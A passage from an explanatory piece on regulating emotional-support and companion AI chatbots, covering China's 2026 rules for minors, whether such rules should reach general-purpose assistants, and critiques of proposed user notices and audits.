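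China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go further. They forbid services to encourage addictive use. Xinhua reports that platforms must also show a pop-up when they detect signs of dependency and intervene when a user is in extreme distress. The strictest rule bans virtual romantic partners and relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Officials had some reason for concern, since over 20% of the more than 8,500 Chinese minors in a 2025 survey said they only wanted to chat with AI and did not want to talk to real people. Like others of this kind, the survey doesn't show whether chatbots caused the preference.

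### Whether rules should cover general-purpose assistants

China's draft rules did not make clear whether they applied only to companion apps or to almost every chatbot. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected their scope to help determine how much difference they made and how burdensome they were. The final text covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). It excludes task-oriented uses such as customer service, work assistance, education and research.

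This line is difficult to apply because a single conversation can move from work assistance to emotional support. A woman who asks an assistant to soften an email to her manager may be describing her divorce half an hour later.

Shi and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the law should apply to systems based on what they do in practice, not what their makers designed them for. They consider SB 243's definition reasonably broad but want it to clearly cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They cite company reports that about 3% of conversations on general-purpose assistants involve emotional support, which is still a very large number of conversations. Kirk and colleagues' British survey supports their argument, because a law restricted to companion apps would miss most of the people who had turned to AI for company or support.

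A rule that suits companions may not suit every assistant. Shi and colleagues propose that services warn new users that AI may reduce their wish for human support, and notify them when a conversation turns from a task to emotional help. The first notice would reach millions of people who only want help with a task, such as fixing a spreadsheet. The second would appear just as someone had begun to confide, and could embarrass them into stopping. It would also depend on software recognising the change, and the open models in *Lost in Delusion* were unreliable at a related task. Nobody has reported a trial of either notice.

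They also want independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with loneliness and declining contact between people. An audit that only compared heavy users with light ones would again have the problem of selection. Companies could learn more by randomly giving some users a version that asks about the absent person's side or suggests a friend, and measuring how often each group sees other people. They already run experiments like this to find out what keeps users on an app.

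Even if rules about emotional support covered assistants, they would miss practical use, which Zhao and colleagues' trial pointed to as a route to isolation. For example, they would not apply when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of phoning an aunt.
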